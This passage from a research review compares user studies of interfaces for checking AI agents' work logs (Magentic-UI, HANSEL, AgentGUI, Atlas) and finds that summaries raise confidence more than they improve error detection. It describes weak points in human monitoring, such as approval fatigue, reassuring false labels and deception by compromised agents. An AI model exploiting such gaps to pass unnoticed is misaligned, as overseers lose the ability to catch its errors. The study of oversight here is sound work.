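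Participants' explanations are the most useful result for designing a grouped summary. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked sensible, for example "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Labels such as "Booked Room 4B", "Shared the report with Dana" and "Emailed Dana the link" can reassure readers in the same way, because they are the steps a sensible assistant would take. But people also felt lost without the process, and one said that the list of requirements tore the context apart. On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI log least of the four displays, but those who ranked the displays as tools for checking put it first.

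For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into the log itself, with highlights and links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The results use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

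| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in missed errors (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence in right answers accepted (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, but the gain could be chance because the interval for the difference includes zero. Accuracy was nearly the same. Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole difference in accuracy.

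The most worrying result is that people using the new interface were slightly more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one. With the ordinary display, they were 1.4 points less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, so doubt was a fair guide to what needed a second look. The interval for this difference between the interfaces only just excludes zero, and it is one of many comparisons in a study of 12 people, so the result needs repeating.

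The check marks may be part of the cause. The researchers based them on the log, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the log got a green check. The study may also understate what the interface can do, because participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves.

### Other studies of agent logs

A test of HANSEL, which reopens the web pages an agent relied on, had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 people to check eight answers each, half of them wrong. Participants used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat answer with source links for the other four, and the step-by-step log was available throughout. They had to submit the correct answer, not just spot mistakes.

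On tasks they got right, people took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. Including every trial gave almost the same difference. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, not a significant difference. When the agent's answer was wrong, people corrected it in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61%) without it. Establishing a difference that small would take about 700 judgements per interface.

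Confidence rose significantly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. The averages combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had done them correctly.

They also coded screen recordings to see where people looked. Among trials with a right answer, people stayed inside HANSEL in 23 of 46 and inside the ordinary interface in 2 of 42. People using the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's search in a browser, which is slow but doesn't depend on anyone's choice of evidence.

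The strongest evidence that a display can help people find facts in a log comes from *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), which compares the researchers' interface with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent. Eight people each read two runs, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions per run about the agent's activity, use of time, output files, commands and errors. The researchers used four runs from two research tasks and balanced the order of the interfaces and the assignment of runs.

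People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. All eight people were faster with AgentGUI on questions about how the agent spent its time (*p* = 0.008, the lowest value this test can give with eight people). The gain in accuracy is less certain because one person scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

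Participants also got hints about where to find each kind of information, so the study measured how well they could look up facts, not whether they would notice something nobody had asked about. AgentGUI mainly separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls and draws a timeline, rather than listing labelled steps, so the faster answers from people using it are weak evidence for grouping.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, studied much longer runs. They asked 14 researchers for two research questions each and had an agent work on every question for about 84 minutes. The runs produced an average of 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other outputs. Participants reviewed one run in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a document viewer, and the other in Atlas, which shows the run as a branching tree of the agent's turns, including directions the agent postponed or ruled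 out.

Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions higher with Atlas (median 6.0 against 3.8), and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload. The ordinary workspace contained the same abandoned directions, but people often couldn't find them in the long chat. This is good evidence that arrangement matters. But Suh and colleagues collected ratings instead of scoring answers, and the Magentic-UI results show that people can feel more confident without catching more errors.

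*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a smaller comparison where five people did the same five tasks in a plain command-line viewer and in one that draws a coding agent's run as a graph. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the graph. With only five participants, recruited for convenience, the study can show that the graph is usable but provides little evidence of how much it helps.

### What the studies leave untested

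None of these studies isolates grouping. Each new display changed several things at once.

| Study | People | What the new display added | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 12 | Requirements, assumptions, highlights, links | Whether an answer is right |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Selected live pages, highlighted evidence | Corrected answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Event types, timeline, console, file previews | Factual questions |
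| Suh and colleagues | 14 | Decision tree, six views of the outputs | Ratings |
| Peng and Li | 12 | Timeline, lasting changes and three other views | Factual questions, risky actions |
| *AgentStepper* | 12 | Commit history with generated messages, stepping through events | Comprehension questions, finding bugs |

A study of grouping alone would keep the screen, the type size, the order of events and the way readers open a step the same, and change only the boundaries and labels. It could include a version with good boundaries and neutral headings such as "Events 7–9". If readers did as well with those headings as with full labels, any benefit of grouping would come from the boundaries. If they did worse, the labels would be affecting their understanding, and a wrong label would presumably affect it too.

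These studies also mostly tested whether people could find the agent's mistakes, not the summary's. Nobody planted a false label in an otherwise accurate list of steps. The check marks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues copied from the log come closest, but the researchers didn't vary them, so we can't tell how many misses the marks caused.

### How people read logs at work

People in these studies knew that someone was watching. In HANSEL's test, a researcher stayed for the whole session and participants were told to submit correct answers. People often check much less at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too long or there was too much of it.

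Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite similar findings. In one set of interviews, 17 developers described spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. In a study of four software engineers, attention declined as a task went on. In Suh and colleagues' study, 13 of the 14 researchers also skimmed their own agents' results and concentrated on what looked important, and only two read them from beginning to end. In separate interviews by the same team, one researcher had found only by accident that an agent had set a sample limit of 20 instead of 2,000.

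Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents in which the choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than whether they could correct them. A test of summaries could therefore count separately how many readers see a problem and how many then do something useful about it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites another study in which supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. The paper also cites evidence that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

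### A practical way in, or false confidence

Few users would read the whole log, so the realistic alternative to a grouped summary is the agent's final message or no check at all. Asking users to approve every action isn't a good substitute. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them, as a core weakness. The report also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. Users who work this way need a short view of what the agent is doing, which the developers who objected to Claude Code's collapsed lines also wanted.

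Summaries may make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. In both the Magentic-UI and HANSEL tests, confidence rose but accuracy did not clearly improve. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) valued information about how an agent had divided a task and which tools it had used, but they questioned whether summaries written by agents were reliable.

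The evidence that the new displays speed up checking is stronger than the evidence that they improve or worsen detection. Three research teams measured time, and people were faster with the new display in all three studies, although the gain for Magentic-UI could be due to chance. The evidence for false confidence rests mainly on one small study with a wide interval. Faster checking is not a success by itself, because people are also fast when they accept a reassuring label without opening the step.

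A fourth version of each run, containing only the agent's final message, would help show whether the summary is useful, since many users read nothing else. If people who read an accurate summary report the deleted booking more often than people who read only the final message, the summary is useful even if a careful reading of the log works better. If both groups miss the deletion equally often and the summary's readers are more confident, the summary has made things worse.

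The evaluator should report the rate of confident misses, which is the share of readers who miss a planted error and rate their confidence at, say, 5 or more out of 7. A display that saves 40 seconds per run but raises this rate shouldn't go to users for runs that can delete data, send messages or make payments. The same display may be acceptable for a web search that the user can easily repeat.
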